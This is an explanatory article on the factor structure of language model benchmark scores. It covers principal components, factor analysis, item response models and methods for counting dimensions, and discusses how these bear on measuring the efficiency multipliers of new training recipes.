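# The factor structure of language model benchmark scores and what it implies for measuring efficiency gains

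## Benchmark scores, training compute and efficiency multipliers

A language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, and can then answer questions, write software or operate a computer. Researchers compare language models by their scores on benchmarks. These scores are correlated, so a model that does well on law questions usually does well on medical questions too. Factor analysis, a statistical method that psychologists developed for intelligence tests, can summarise these correlations with one general dimension and a few smaller ones.

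Better training methods let a developer reach a given score with less computation, and analysts express the saving as a multiplier on computing power. The same improvement can have a multiplier of 5 on one benchmark and more than 60 on another. This gap must come from faulty measurement if all benchmarks draw on one ability, but it may be real if they draw on several, in which case a single multiplier doesn't fully describe the improvement.

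### Benchmarks and the score matrix

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. GPQA Diamond contains multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, MATH Level 5 contains high-school competition problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests coding. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. Its usable range is often narrower than 0 to 100, because random guessing scores about 25% when each question has four options, and errors in the benchmark can keep even a flawless model below 100%. Some analysts therefore rescale scores so that guessing counts as zero.

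A score matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Here is a small one with models from 2026. The scores for OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. The scores for AutomationBench-AA, a test of business workflows, come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks many developers' models.

| Model | OSWorld 2.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
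|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | 69% |
| Grok 4.6 | – | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | – | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | 60% |

Tables of benchmark scores usually have many empty cells. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) compiles 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which leaves about four in five cells empty, even after excluding every model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Many of the scores came from outside sources, which generally do not run every model with the same supporting software, so two scores on the same benchmark may differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

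### Training compute and the S-curve

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer spends on training a model. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use the standard approximation

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of words that make up its training text. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The range between models is enormous. Among the 809 models that Mertens and his co-authors studied, one at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, which is why analysts nearly always work with the logarithm.

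A model family is a set of models of different sizes that a developer trains with the same recipe, meaning the same algorithms and data. Llama 2, which Meta released at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, is an example. Families are useful for measuring the effect of compute because compute varies within them while the recipe stays the same. Across the field, newer recipes tend to be used with more compute, which makes it hard to tell which of the two raised the scores. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of compute only within families, using three generations of Llama with four models each.

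Plotted against the logarithm of training compute, a benchmark score usually follows an S-curve. It stays near the guessing level while models are too weak for the test, climbs through the middle, and flattens as they approach full marks. A convenient way to handle the curve is to replace the score y, written as a fraction, by its log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)). This straightens the S into a line:

log-odds of score = a + b × log₁₀(training compute).

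The slope b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and the level a reflects how good the recipe is. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.79, holding release period and developer constant. With that slope, ten times the compute raises a score from 5% to 10%, from 50% to 69%, or from 90% to 95%. The same increase in compute adds 19 points in the middle of the curve and 5 at either end, so raw percentage points are a poor unit for comparing improvements. Models of quite different ability can also have almost the same score at the flat ends of the curve.

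### Efficiency multipliers and effective compute

A new training recipe's efficiency multiplier is how many times as much training compute an older recipe needs to reach the same score. If the old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 10²³, the multiplier is 10²⁴ / 10²³ = 10.

Much of the literature uses the term compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to techniques that developers add after the main training run. The paper takes the score of a model with training compute C and the technique, then estimates the larger amount of compute, C′, that a model without the technique would need to match that score. The gain is C′/C.

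Effective compute is training compute times the efficiency multiplier. In the example, a run of 10²³ FLOP under the new recipe has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the old recipe would need that much to reach the same score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the development of AI, described this in a February 2026 newsletter as the whole curve shifting left, so that every score takes a tenth of the compute it did before. In the straightened formula, an improvement that raises a by d has a multiplier of 10^(d/b). On a benchmark where compute helps little, b is small, so a modest rise in score translates into a very large multiplier.

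In practice C′ is nearly always an estimate, because nobody trained the larger old-style model. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) applies the usual method to reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to OpenAI's GPT series, found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. This gave a multiplier of about 9 on GPQA Diamond. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation o1 uses while answering, so the figure does not measure the effect of better training alone. When a multiplier is very large, C′ can also correspond to a training run that would need more text than exists.

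A multiplier is a single number only if the old and new curves are parallel; otherwise it depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore define it in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* as a function f(C), such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. They compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the LSTM, an older design, and measured how much compute each needed to reach a target prediction error. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a lenient target and 29 times at a strict one. So a claim that an advance "is worth a factor of 10" is incomplete without the reference recipe and the scale of the comparison.

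Efficiency multipliers combine by multiplication, so it makes sense to add and average their logarithms, measured in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The average of 10 and 1,000 is then 100, rather than 505. However, the product of separately measured gains can exceed the gain from using the improvements together. Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements whose individual multipliers had a product of 21.7 and obtained a multiplier of 7.9.

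### Why the choice of benchmark matters

The same advance can have very different multipliers on different benchmarks. The spread of these multipliers is the dispersion of the advance.

| Advance | Lower multiplier | Higher multiplier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer: teaching a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | 1 (translation) | over 20 (factual knowledge, mathematics) | Davidson and colleagues |
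| Further training on carefully cleaned scientific and technical text | about 5 (science and engineering) | over 67 (mathematics) | Davidson and colleagues |
| InstructGPT: training on human examples and preferences | 1 (many language tasks) | over 3,900 (following instructions) | Davidson and colleagues |
| Progress shared by all developers, from 2022–23 to 2024–25 | 7.5 (MMLU-Pro) | 11 (MATH Level 5) | Mertens and colleagues |

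The two figures differ by at least 1.1 orders of magnitude for the cleaned text and by less than 0.2 for shared progress. Some of this is expected, since a calculator should help with arithmetic but not with translation. The figures for single techniques are also rough, because Davidson and his co-authors used results from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and could often establish only a lower bound.

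Reasoning training is harder to set aside because it helps on most benchmarks. But for one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI found a multiplier four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME, a mock mathematics olympiad qualifier, as on GPQA Diamond. On roughly a tenth of the benchmarks with suitable data, reasoning models showed essentially no improvement, which implies a multiplier of about 1. OpenAI's models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH Level 5, while Anthropic's gained more on MATH Level 5, so fixed properties of the benchmarks cannot be the only cause of these differences.

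The dispersion in multipliers could be measurement error. Suppose a model's true score is 50%, but a lucky choice of prompt, or test questions that leaked into its training text, raises the measured score to 60%. The log-odds rise by 0.41. On the MMLU-Pro slope of 0.79, this looks like a compute multiplier of 10^(0.41/0.79), or a little over 3, and on a benchmark with half that slope it looks like more than 10. Measurement errors can therefore produce a fair amount of dispersion between single pairs of models, but they matter less for averages over many models, such as the 7.5 and 11 in the table.

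If models differed in only one ability, every benchmark would yield the same multiplier for a new training recipe, apart from error. An old-recipe model with enough extra compute to match the new model's ability would tie with it on every benchmark. But suppose models differ in two abilities, mathematics and factual knowledge, and the new recipe improves mathematics more. An old-recipe model with enough compute to tie on mathematics will then be ahead on knowledge. No single amount of extra compute makes the two models equal, so each benchmark has its own multiplier. The number of dimensions in the score matrix is therefore evidence on whether the dispersion in multipliers is real or only error.

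Ho and colleagues express the one-ability assumption as a formula. Each model has a capability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and the predicted score is an S-shaped function of slope × (capability − difficulty). The formula is deliberately simple, but on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, its predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. The errors vary by developer. Claude models tend to score higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, while Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, and they accept that one number cannot fully describe a model.

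Rankings also change from one domain to another among newer models. According to a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on an index of mathematics benchmarks but scored 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The order could not reverse if a single ability determined every score and there were no measurement error. But the software engineering gap is only three points, so this one case is weak evidence for more than one ability.

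### The positive manifold and Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren's results in classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the discrimination of musical pitch all correlated positively, with coefficients from 0.40 to 0.83. This tendency for people who do well on one test of ability to do well on others is called the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g, that contributes to every test, along with a specific factor for each. In people, g commonly accounts for a little over 40% of the variation in test scores. The positive manifold is even stronger in language models. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between tests across 1,232 models.

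A factor describes differences within a population of test-takers and need not correspond to any mechanism inside one of them. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) give two examples in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*. If several thermometers agree, their common factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated quantities, but it causes none of them. Positive correlations between tests alone cannot show which case applies to g. As Schmank, Goring and colleagues (2019) point out in *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, g follows mathematically from these correlations without being needed to explain them. Tests may correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of basic processes. Separate abilities may also help one another grow, as in the mathematical model of *A dynamical model of general intelligence*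 (2006), which produces the correlations without a common cause.

For language models, the population is the set of rows in the score matrix. The models in these rows vary widely in size, from 1 million to 180 billion parameters in Ilić's data, and greater size tends to raise every score. An efficiency multiplier measures the narrower effect of changing the recipe. Even if there is a strong general factor across all the rows, a new recipe could improve mathematics far more than factual knowledge. Similarly, *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, a study of healthy younger adults, found that g was less prominent in one person's day-to-day fluctuations than in the differences between people.

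## How a table of scores is reduced to a few factors

Suppose many language models are tested on four benchmarks, two in mathematics and two in coding. Across models, the two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.8, and so do the two coding benchmarks. Each mathematics benchmark correlates at 0.6 with each coding benchmark. The example contains two skills by construction, although models that are better at one tend to be better at the other. It is small enough to work through by hand, and it shows how easily a standard analysis can miss the second skill.

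### From scores to principal components

The analyst first standardises the scores, subtracting each benchmark's mean over all models and dividing by its standard deviation. On a benchmark with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points, a score of 70% becomes +1. Every benchmark then has a variance of 1, so none can dominate the analysis merely because its scores are widely spread.

The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which is the average product of their standardised scores:

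| | Maths A | Maths B | Coding A | Coding B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths A | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Maths B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Coding A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coding B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The variance of a weighted sum is the total of the table's entries after each is multiplied by the weights of its row and its column. With a weight of ½ on every benchmark, each entry is multiplied by ¼. The sixteen entries add up to 12, so the variance is 3.0, and no other weights give a larger variance. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the matrix.

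Each further component has the largest variance possible while being uncorrelated with those before it. Here the second component has an eigenvalue of 0.6, with weights of +½ on mathematics and −½ on coding. It measures whether a model is better at mathematics or at coding, given its overall level. Of the last two components, one contrasts Maths A with Maths B and the other contrasts Coding A with Coding B. Each has an eigenvalue of 0.2.

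The eigenvalues add up to 4, the number of benchmarks, so the first component accounts for 3.0/4 = 75% of the variance, the second for 15%, and the other two for 5% each. A benchmark's loading on a component is its weight times the square root of the component's eigenvalue, which equals the correlation between the benchmark and the component. All four benchmarks load 0.87 on the first component. On the second, the mathematics benchmarks load 0.39 and the coding benchmarks −0.39.

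The first component can take 75% of the variance whether the benchmarks measure one skill or two. Suppose instead that one skill lies behind all four benchmarks and that every pair correlates at 0.67. The eigenvalues are then 3.0, 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33, and the first component again takes 75%. The two tables differ only in how the remaining quarter of the variance is split. It is spread evenly over the other three components when there is one skill, while more than half of it falls on the second component when there are two.

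### Shared variance and factor analysis

PCA describes all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to one benchmark, such as an unusual answer format. Factor analysis separates the two. In the notation of Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, it assumes

x = Lf + e,

where x is a model's list of benchmark scores, f its levels on a few latent skills, L the table of loadings, and e a separate error for each benchmark. PCA with a few components amounts to the same equation without e, as Kearns points out. The part of a benchmark's variance that comes from the latent skills is its communality, and the rest is its uniqueness.

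In the four-benchmark example, two factors reproduce every correlation if each benchmark has a communality of 0.8 and a uniqueness of 0.2. A common algorithm, principal axis factoring, finds these values iteratively. It first replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with the share of each benchmark's variance that the other three can predict, which is 0.67. It then extracts two factors and calculates the share of each benchmark's variance that they explain, which is 0.73. This new value replaces 0.67 on the diagonal, and the algorithm extracts the factors again. The second round gives 0.77, and the values eventually converge to 0.80.

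The two factors account for 70% and 10% of the total variance, compared with 75% and 15% for the first two principal components. The ten-point difference in the totals is variance specific to single benchmarks, which PCA includes in its components. This split between shared and specific variance assumes that the four benchmarks are equally reliable. Without that assumption, other splits fit the correlations just as well, because two benchmarks per skill are too few to determine a unique one.

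The choice between factor analysis and PCA can change the results on real scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applied both to 60 models and 44 tasks. The strongest dimension was similar under both, but the two methods' rankings of models along matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73. The paper also compares each method's average skill score with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. Over 13 models, the correlation was 0.73 for factor analysis and 0.28 for PCA. This is weak evidence for factor analysis, since a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86.

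### Item response models

PCA and factor analysis both assume that scores rise in a straight line with skill, but benchmark scores follow an S-curve. Item response models, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, build the curve in. In the three-parameter version that Kearns describes, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

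Here b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing the answer, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models whose ability is just below b from those just above. On a question with four options and a discrimination of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 80%, or to 96% if the discrimination is 3.

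The same curve describes the expected score on a whole benchmark if all its questions are equally difficult. Ho and colleagues' formula has this form, with one ability and no guessing term. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) allows several abilities. It replaces a(θ − b) with a weighted sum of latent skills plus a constant, and the weights act as loadings. The result is a factor analysis in which an S-curve converts this sum into an expected score.

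Ignoring the curved relationship between ability and score can make one skill look like two. For example, two easy benchmarks and two hard ones might all draw on a single ability. Weak models differ mainly on the easy pair because they all score near the guessing rate on the hard pair, while strong models get nearly full marks on the easy pair and differ mainly on the hard one. The easy benchmarks then correlate more closely with each other than with the hard ones, and a linear analysis may produce a second factor that reflects only difficulty. Kearns reduces this problem by subtracting the guessing rate and converting scores to log-odds before the factor analysis, but the conversion is undefined for scores at or below the guessing rate.

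Item response models also handle empty cells more easily. PCA needs a complete table, so an analyst has to drop models or fill the gaps with estimates. An item response model can be fitted to whatever scores exist, but this approach is safe only if the gaps are unrelated to the missing scores. Cai and colleagues combined two versions of a leaderboard, each with its own benchmarks, and acknowledged that the resulting blocks of missing scores could bias their results.

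### Rotation and the meaning of a skill

When there are two or more factors, the correlations do not determine which skills the factors represent. All three descriptions below reproduce the example exactly, apart from rounding.

| Description | Loadings of mathematics benchmarks | Loadings of coding benchmarks | Correlation between factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general skill and a contrast | 0.84 and 0.32 | 0.84 and −0.32 | 0 |
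| Two uncorrelated skills | 0.82 and 0.37 | 0.37 and 0.82 | 0 |
| Two correlated skills | 0.89 and 0 | 0 and 0.89 | 0.75 |

In the last row, for instance, two mathematics benchmarks correlate at 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.8, and a mathematics and a coding benchmark correlate at 0.89 × 0.75 × 0.89 = 0.6. Moving from one description to another is called rotation. Analysts usually rotate towards loadings that are either large or close to zero, because this makes the factors easier to name. The popular varimax method does this while keeping the factors uncorrelated, and produces the middle row.

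The reason for this freedom is simple algebra. Let m be a model's mathematics skill and c its coding skill. Its average skill, (m + c)/2, and its tilt towards mathematics, (m − c)/2, contain the same information: adding them gives m, and subtracting the tilt from the average gives c. Any benchmark score that is a weighted sum of m and c is therefore also a weighted sum of average and tilt. In general, for any invertible matrix G,

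Lf = (LG⁻¹)(Gf).

Replacing the skills f with Gf and the loadings L with LG⁻¹, where G is an invertible matrix, leaves every predicted score unchanged. If G were not invertible, the new skills would lose information about the old ones. With one skill, G is a single number, so only the skill's unit and sign are arbitrary.

An analyst therefore has to choose the axes on other grounds. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) fits the skills without constraints and rotates them afterwards. Cai and colleagues instead select anchor benchmarks, each of which may load on only one skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) for logical and linguistic reasoning. This makes the skills easier to interpret, but what "mathematics" means in the model depends on what MATH tests.

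When measuring efficiency gains, the choice of axes can change whether we conclude that a new training recipe improved "reasoning" more than "knowledge", but it doesn't change the recipe's predicted gain on each benchmark or the number of dimensions.

### Rules for the number of dimensions

There are many rules for deciding how many dimensions to keep, and they disagree even on four benchmarks.

| Rule | Dimensions kept in the example | Tendency |
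|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | 1 | Few in small tables with strong correlations; many in tables with hundreds of columns |
| 85% of variance | 2 | Many when single benchmarks are noisy |
| Scree plot | 1 or 2 | Depends on the reader |
| Parallel analysis of components | 1 | Few when one factor is very strong |
| Parallel analysis of factors | 2 | Many when there are very many models |
| Akaike information criterion | 2 | Many when there are very many models |
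| Held-out prediction | 2 | Few when there are few models |
| Participation ratio | 1.7 | Few when one component dominates; many with noisy pass/fail data |

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, the variance of a single standardised benchmark. The four-benchmark example has only one such eigenvalue, but the result depends on the number of benchmarks. With five mathematics and five coding benchmarks and the same correlations, the second eigenvalue rises from 0.6 to 1.2, so the rule keeps two components, matching the number of skills. Maimon and colleagues combined the rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. In the four-benchmark example, that requirement alone would keep two components, which together explain 90%.

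A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order, and the analyst keeps the factors whose eigenvalues come before the curve flattens. With eigenvalues of 3.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the largest drop comes after the first value and the flat stretch begins after the second, so the analyst could defend keeping either one factor or two.

Horn's parallel analysis sets its threshold using random data. In a common version, the analyst shuffles each column of the score matrix separately, which keeps each benchmark's scores but destroys the correlations between benchmarks. After many shuffles, the analyst compares the first real eigenvalue with the average first eigenvalue of the shuffled tables, then the second with the second, and so on. The analyst stops at the first real eigenvalue that is no larger than the shuffled average. Some analysts use the 95th percentile instead of the average. In the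 example, the shuffled tables have four eigenvalues near 1, so the analyst keeps the first factor, with an eigenvalue of 3.0, and drops the second, with 0.6.

Another version works on factors, replacing the 1s on the diagonal with estimates of shared variance before computing the eigenvalues. With the starting estimate of 0.67, the example's eigenvalues become 2.67, 0.27, −0.13 and −0.13, while those of shuffled tables are near 0. The second factor passes if there are a hundred or more models. The two versions can agree, as in a worked example in *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020), where both indicate four dimensions.

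When the table has very many rows, the eigenvalues of random data are all close to 1 in the component version of parallel analysis, so it becomes Kaiser's rule. In the factor version they are close to 0, so it keeps even trivial factors. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) reports an example from a very large set of measurements of program code. Parallel analysis with a threshold of zero suggested 21 factors, while Kaiser's rule suggested 5, the scree plot between 2 and 7, and theory 6.

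A strong general factor causes the opposite error, in which smaller factors are missed. Shuffling a column leaves its variance unchanged, including the part that came from the general factor, so that part counts as noise and raises the threshold for the other factors. Dobriban and Owen call this shadowing in *Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) and mention students' overall ability in educational testing as a typical cause. In *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), Dobriban proved for certain statistical models with many columns that the shuffling method reliably selects large components but misses smaller ones. In the simulations in *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020), shadowing occurred only when the stronger signal was over four times as strong as the weaker one.

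To correct for this, Dobriban and Owen subtract the first factor and test what remains. In the example, this leaves each benchmark with a variance of 0.25. Shuffling the remainders gives eigenvalues near 0.25, so the second component, at 0.6, passes easily. But the correction can also keep too many factors. After a second subtraction, each benchmark has a variance of 0.1, and the last two eigenvalues, both 0.2, pass as well, although they reflect only differences between benchmarks of the same skill. The method is meant for much larger tables, but Dobriban and Owen believe it chose too many factors in one of their data sets. According to *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026), large signals still distort the improved versions of the method.

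Information criteria compare complete statistical models and penalise each additional parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2 × log-likelihood + 2 × number of parameters,

and lower values are better. Take 100 language models with normally distributed scores and exactly the correlations of the example. The best single factor implies a correlation of 0.67 for every pair. Two correlated skills, each with its own two benchmarks, fit perfectly and need one more parameter, the correlation between the skills. The first term of the AIC falls by 43 and the penalty rises by 2, so the criterion clearly favours two skills. On real leaderboards the result can be less clear. When Cai and colleagues tried one to twelve skills on twelve benchmarks, the AIC fell steeply up to three and levelled off after four. They chose four, which involves the same kind of judgement as reading a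 scree plot.

Held-out prediction tests whether an additional factor helps with new data. The analyst fits each candidate solution to some of the models, then uses it to predict each score of the remaining models from their other scores. To predict Maths A, the one-factor solution gives equal weight to the other three benchmarks, and its squared error is 43% of the variance. The two-factor solution gives Maths B six times as much weight as either coding benchmark, and the error falls to 33%. These figures assume that the analyst knows the correlations exactly. With few models, errors in the estimated loadings can outweigh the improvement. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Haslbeck and van Bork, 2024) reports simulations in which this approach did slightly better than existing methods, including parallel analysis.

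In the example, most of the methods that find both skills examine what remains after accounting for the dominant dimension. Methods that compare the second eigenvalue with the variance of a whole benchmark find only one skill, because the two skills are so strongly correlated that the first component contains most of the variance. Real benchmark scores are also strongly correlated, so if Kaiser's rule or parallel analysis of components finds only one dimension, that is weak evidence against a second skill.

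### The participation ratio and BenchScope

The participation ratio summarises all the eigenvalues in one number, without a threshold:

participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues).

It equals 1 if one component accounts for all the variance, and K if K components share it equally. In the example it is 4² / (3.0² + 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 16 / 9.44, or about 1.7.

*The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, a neuroscience paper, gives an equivalent formula based on covariances. For N standardised benchmarks it reduces to N / (1 + (N − 1)q), where q is the average squared correlation between different benchmarks. The ratio therefore depends on how strong the correlations are, but not on which benchmarks they link. The one-skill table in which every pair correlates at 0.67 has a participation ratio of 1.71 and the two-skill table has 1.69, so a value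 of about 1.7 cannot show whether a second skill exists.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) uses the participation ratio, which it calls effective dimensionality, to look for redundancy in 22 benchmarks and benchmark suites. Its main case is the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a public ranking for which the company Hugging Face tested 4,576 models on six benchmarks: IFEval, BBH, MATH, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about short narratives) and MMLU-Pro. The effective dimensionality is 1.66, and the first component accounts for 75.6% of the variance. These two figures imply that the second component accounts for between 12% and 18%. The leaderboard thus looks much like the four-benchmark example, and here too the summary figures alone don't show how many skills underlie the scores.

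The leaderboard's six scores overlap heavily. Models' ranks on BBH and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.96, and removing MMLU-Pro changes the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval changes it by 0.30, more than removing any other benchmark does. Even so, the smaller dimensions affect which model comes first. When Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 random sets of weights for the six benchmarks, the top model changed in 38% of them. The model that ranked first under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH.

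To validate the measure, they generated artificial pass/fail results from item response models with 1 to 20 abilities, using 500 tasks and 100 simulated test-takers. Effective dimensionality put the data sets in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.98, but exceeded the true number of abilities by a factor of 1.5 to 8. Parallel analysis was more accurate. On real benchmarks, with each question or task as a separate column, the methods gave very different numbers:

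| Benchmark | Effective dimensionality | Parallel analysis | Kaiser's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 3 | 8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 6.2 | 3 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 7.9 | 4 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programming) | 28.9 | 9 | 43 |

Effective dimensionality can be higher or lower than the number of factors. Noise in single pass/fail answers inflates it, which is why Sha and Zhao describe it as an upper bound. But on BFCL it is half the figure from parallel analysis, and in the four-benchmark example it is below 2 although there are two skills. The leaderboard's six scores are averages over many questions, which removes much of the noise, so there is no reason to assume that 1.66 is too high.

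The result also depends on how the scores are processed. Sha and Zhao subtract each benchmark's mean but do not normally divide by the standard deviation, so benchmarks with widely spread scores count for more. Splitting benchmarks into subtasks raises the result, which was 4.5 for 188 models with separate scores on 43 subtasks of the same leaderboard.

The effective dimensionality also depends on which models are in the table. It ranged from 1.49 to 2.20 across seven subsets of the leaderboard, such as single model families and size ranges. When Sha and Zhao sorted the models by average score and analysed them in groups of 500, it was 2.65 among the weakest models, 1.40 in the upper middle and 2.52 among the strongest. Individual correlations can also change sign. MATH and MuSR correlate at about +0.5 across the whole leaderboard but at −0.64 among the 188 models with subtask scores. Sha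 and Zhao attribute this reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes.

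## What factor studies of language models have found

Published factor analyses of language models report between one and eight dimensions. Nearly all find that benchmark scores correlate positively and that one general dimension explains a large share of the variance. Their findings differ on the remaining variance, and much of the difference comes from the choice of method, benchmarks and models.

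A short formula makes the studies easier to compare. If N benchmarks have an average correlation of r, the sum of their standardised scores accounts for

r + (1 − r)/N

of the total variance. The first principal component accounts for at least as much, because it uses the best possible weights. In the four-benchmark example r is 0.67, and the formula gives 75%. A large general component is therefore mostly another way of reporting a high average correlation.

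### Studies that found one general factor

The early studies of the general factor covered models far weaker than current ones, but they introduced most of the questions that later work has had to address. In 2023 Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The data initially included 60 subtests, 57 of which were subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that ranges from philosophy to college mathematics. Ilić dropped every subtest on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, which is close to the score expected from guessing. This left 22 subtests, 19 of them from MMLU. One factor accounted for 85% of the variance, which matches what the formula gives for an average correlation of 0.84.

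The rules for choosing the number of factors gave different results even here. Kaiser's rule and the scree plot indicated one factor, and parallel analysis indicated two. Ilić rejected the second factor because it correlated at 0.8 with the first, raised the explained variance only from 85.4% to 87%, and was the main factor for just one subtest, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The second factor's almost complete reliance on one subtest is a better reason to reject it than the correlation, which is not a strong reason on its own because separate skills can correlate almost as highly. Mathematics and coding are separate skills by construction in the four-benchmark example, and they correlate at 0.75.

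Ilić also found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in 88 models' scores on GLUE, an older set of ten language-understanding tests. As a further check, he extracted the general factor from two separate random sets of ten leaderboard subtests, and repeated this a hundred times. The two versions correlated at 0.99 on average. Nearly all the subtests were MMLU subjects with the same four-option format, so this is good evidence that the factor is reliable within this kind of exam, but not that the same factor would appear in programming or tool use.

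A year later, Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for four abilities from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. They chose twelve tests to represent these abilities, nine of which again came from MMLU. They removed near-copies from a set of 3,862 models, leaving 591, although the results were much the same with 2,415. The correlations between tests were all positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with a mean of 0.73.

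Ilić and Gignac did not find the four planned abilities. Their model with four factors under a general one gave two of the four negative unexplained variance, which is impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but that fitted the correlations poorly. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a smaller one. The general factor had a mean loading of 0.81 and accounted for 65.6% of the variance. The smaller factor covered the knowledge and reading tests, with a mean loading of 0.50. The model fitted acceptably only after they added extra correlations between three pairs of similar tests.

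This result can be described as a two-factor model, as Kearns does, or cited as evidence for a single dominant factor, as other papers do. Part of the drop from 85% to 65.6% between the two studies comes from the difference in method. With twelve tests and a mean correlation of 0.73, the first principal component must account for at least 75% of the variance. The bifactor model gives a lower figure because it assigns part of the shared variance to the smaller factor.

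The general factor is stronger in models than in people, for whom the same paper gives average correlations of about 0.45 to 0.50. One reason may be that the tests measure models very reliably, since random error lowers correlations. The twelve tests had a median reliability of 0.97, compared with a mean of 0.88 for the parts of a standard human intelligence test. The mean correlation among the shorter tests was 0.63. Ilić and Gignac also accept that the general factor may be somewhat inflated because their tests were similar and none involved spatial tasks.

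*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar result with newer models and a more varied set of tests. It analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it at more than 0.76.

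This is good evidence for a general factor but, as in the four-benchmark example, weak evidence against smaller ones. A second component would need to explain roughly 10% of the variance, or 40% of what the first leaves unexplained, to pass parallel analysis of components.

Epoch AI looked more directly for smaller dimensions by comparing 17 benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73 overall, 0.79 within the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 across categories. If each category measured one skill and nothing else, these medians would imply that the skills correlate at about 0.68/0.79 = 0.86. By this rough estimate, the categories are distinct but overlap even more than mathematics and coding do in the example.

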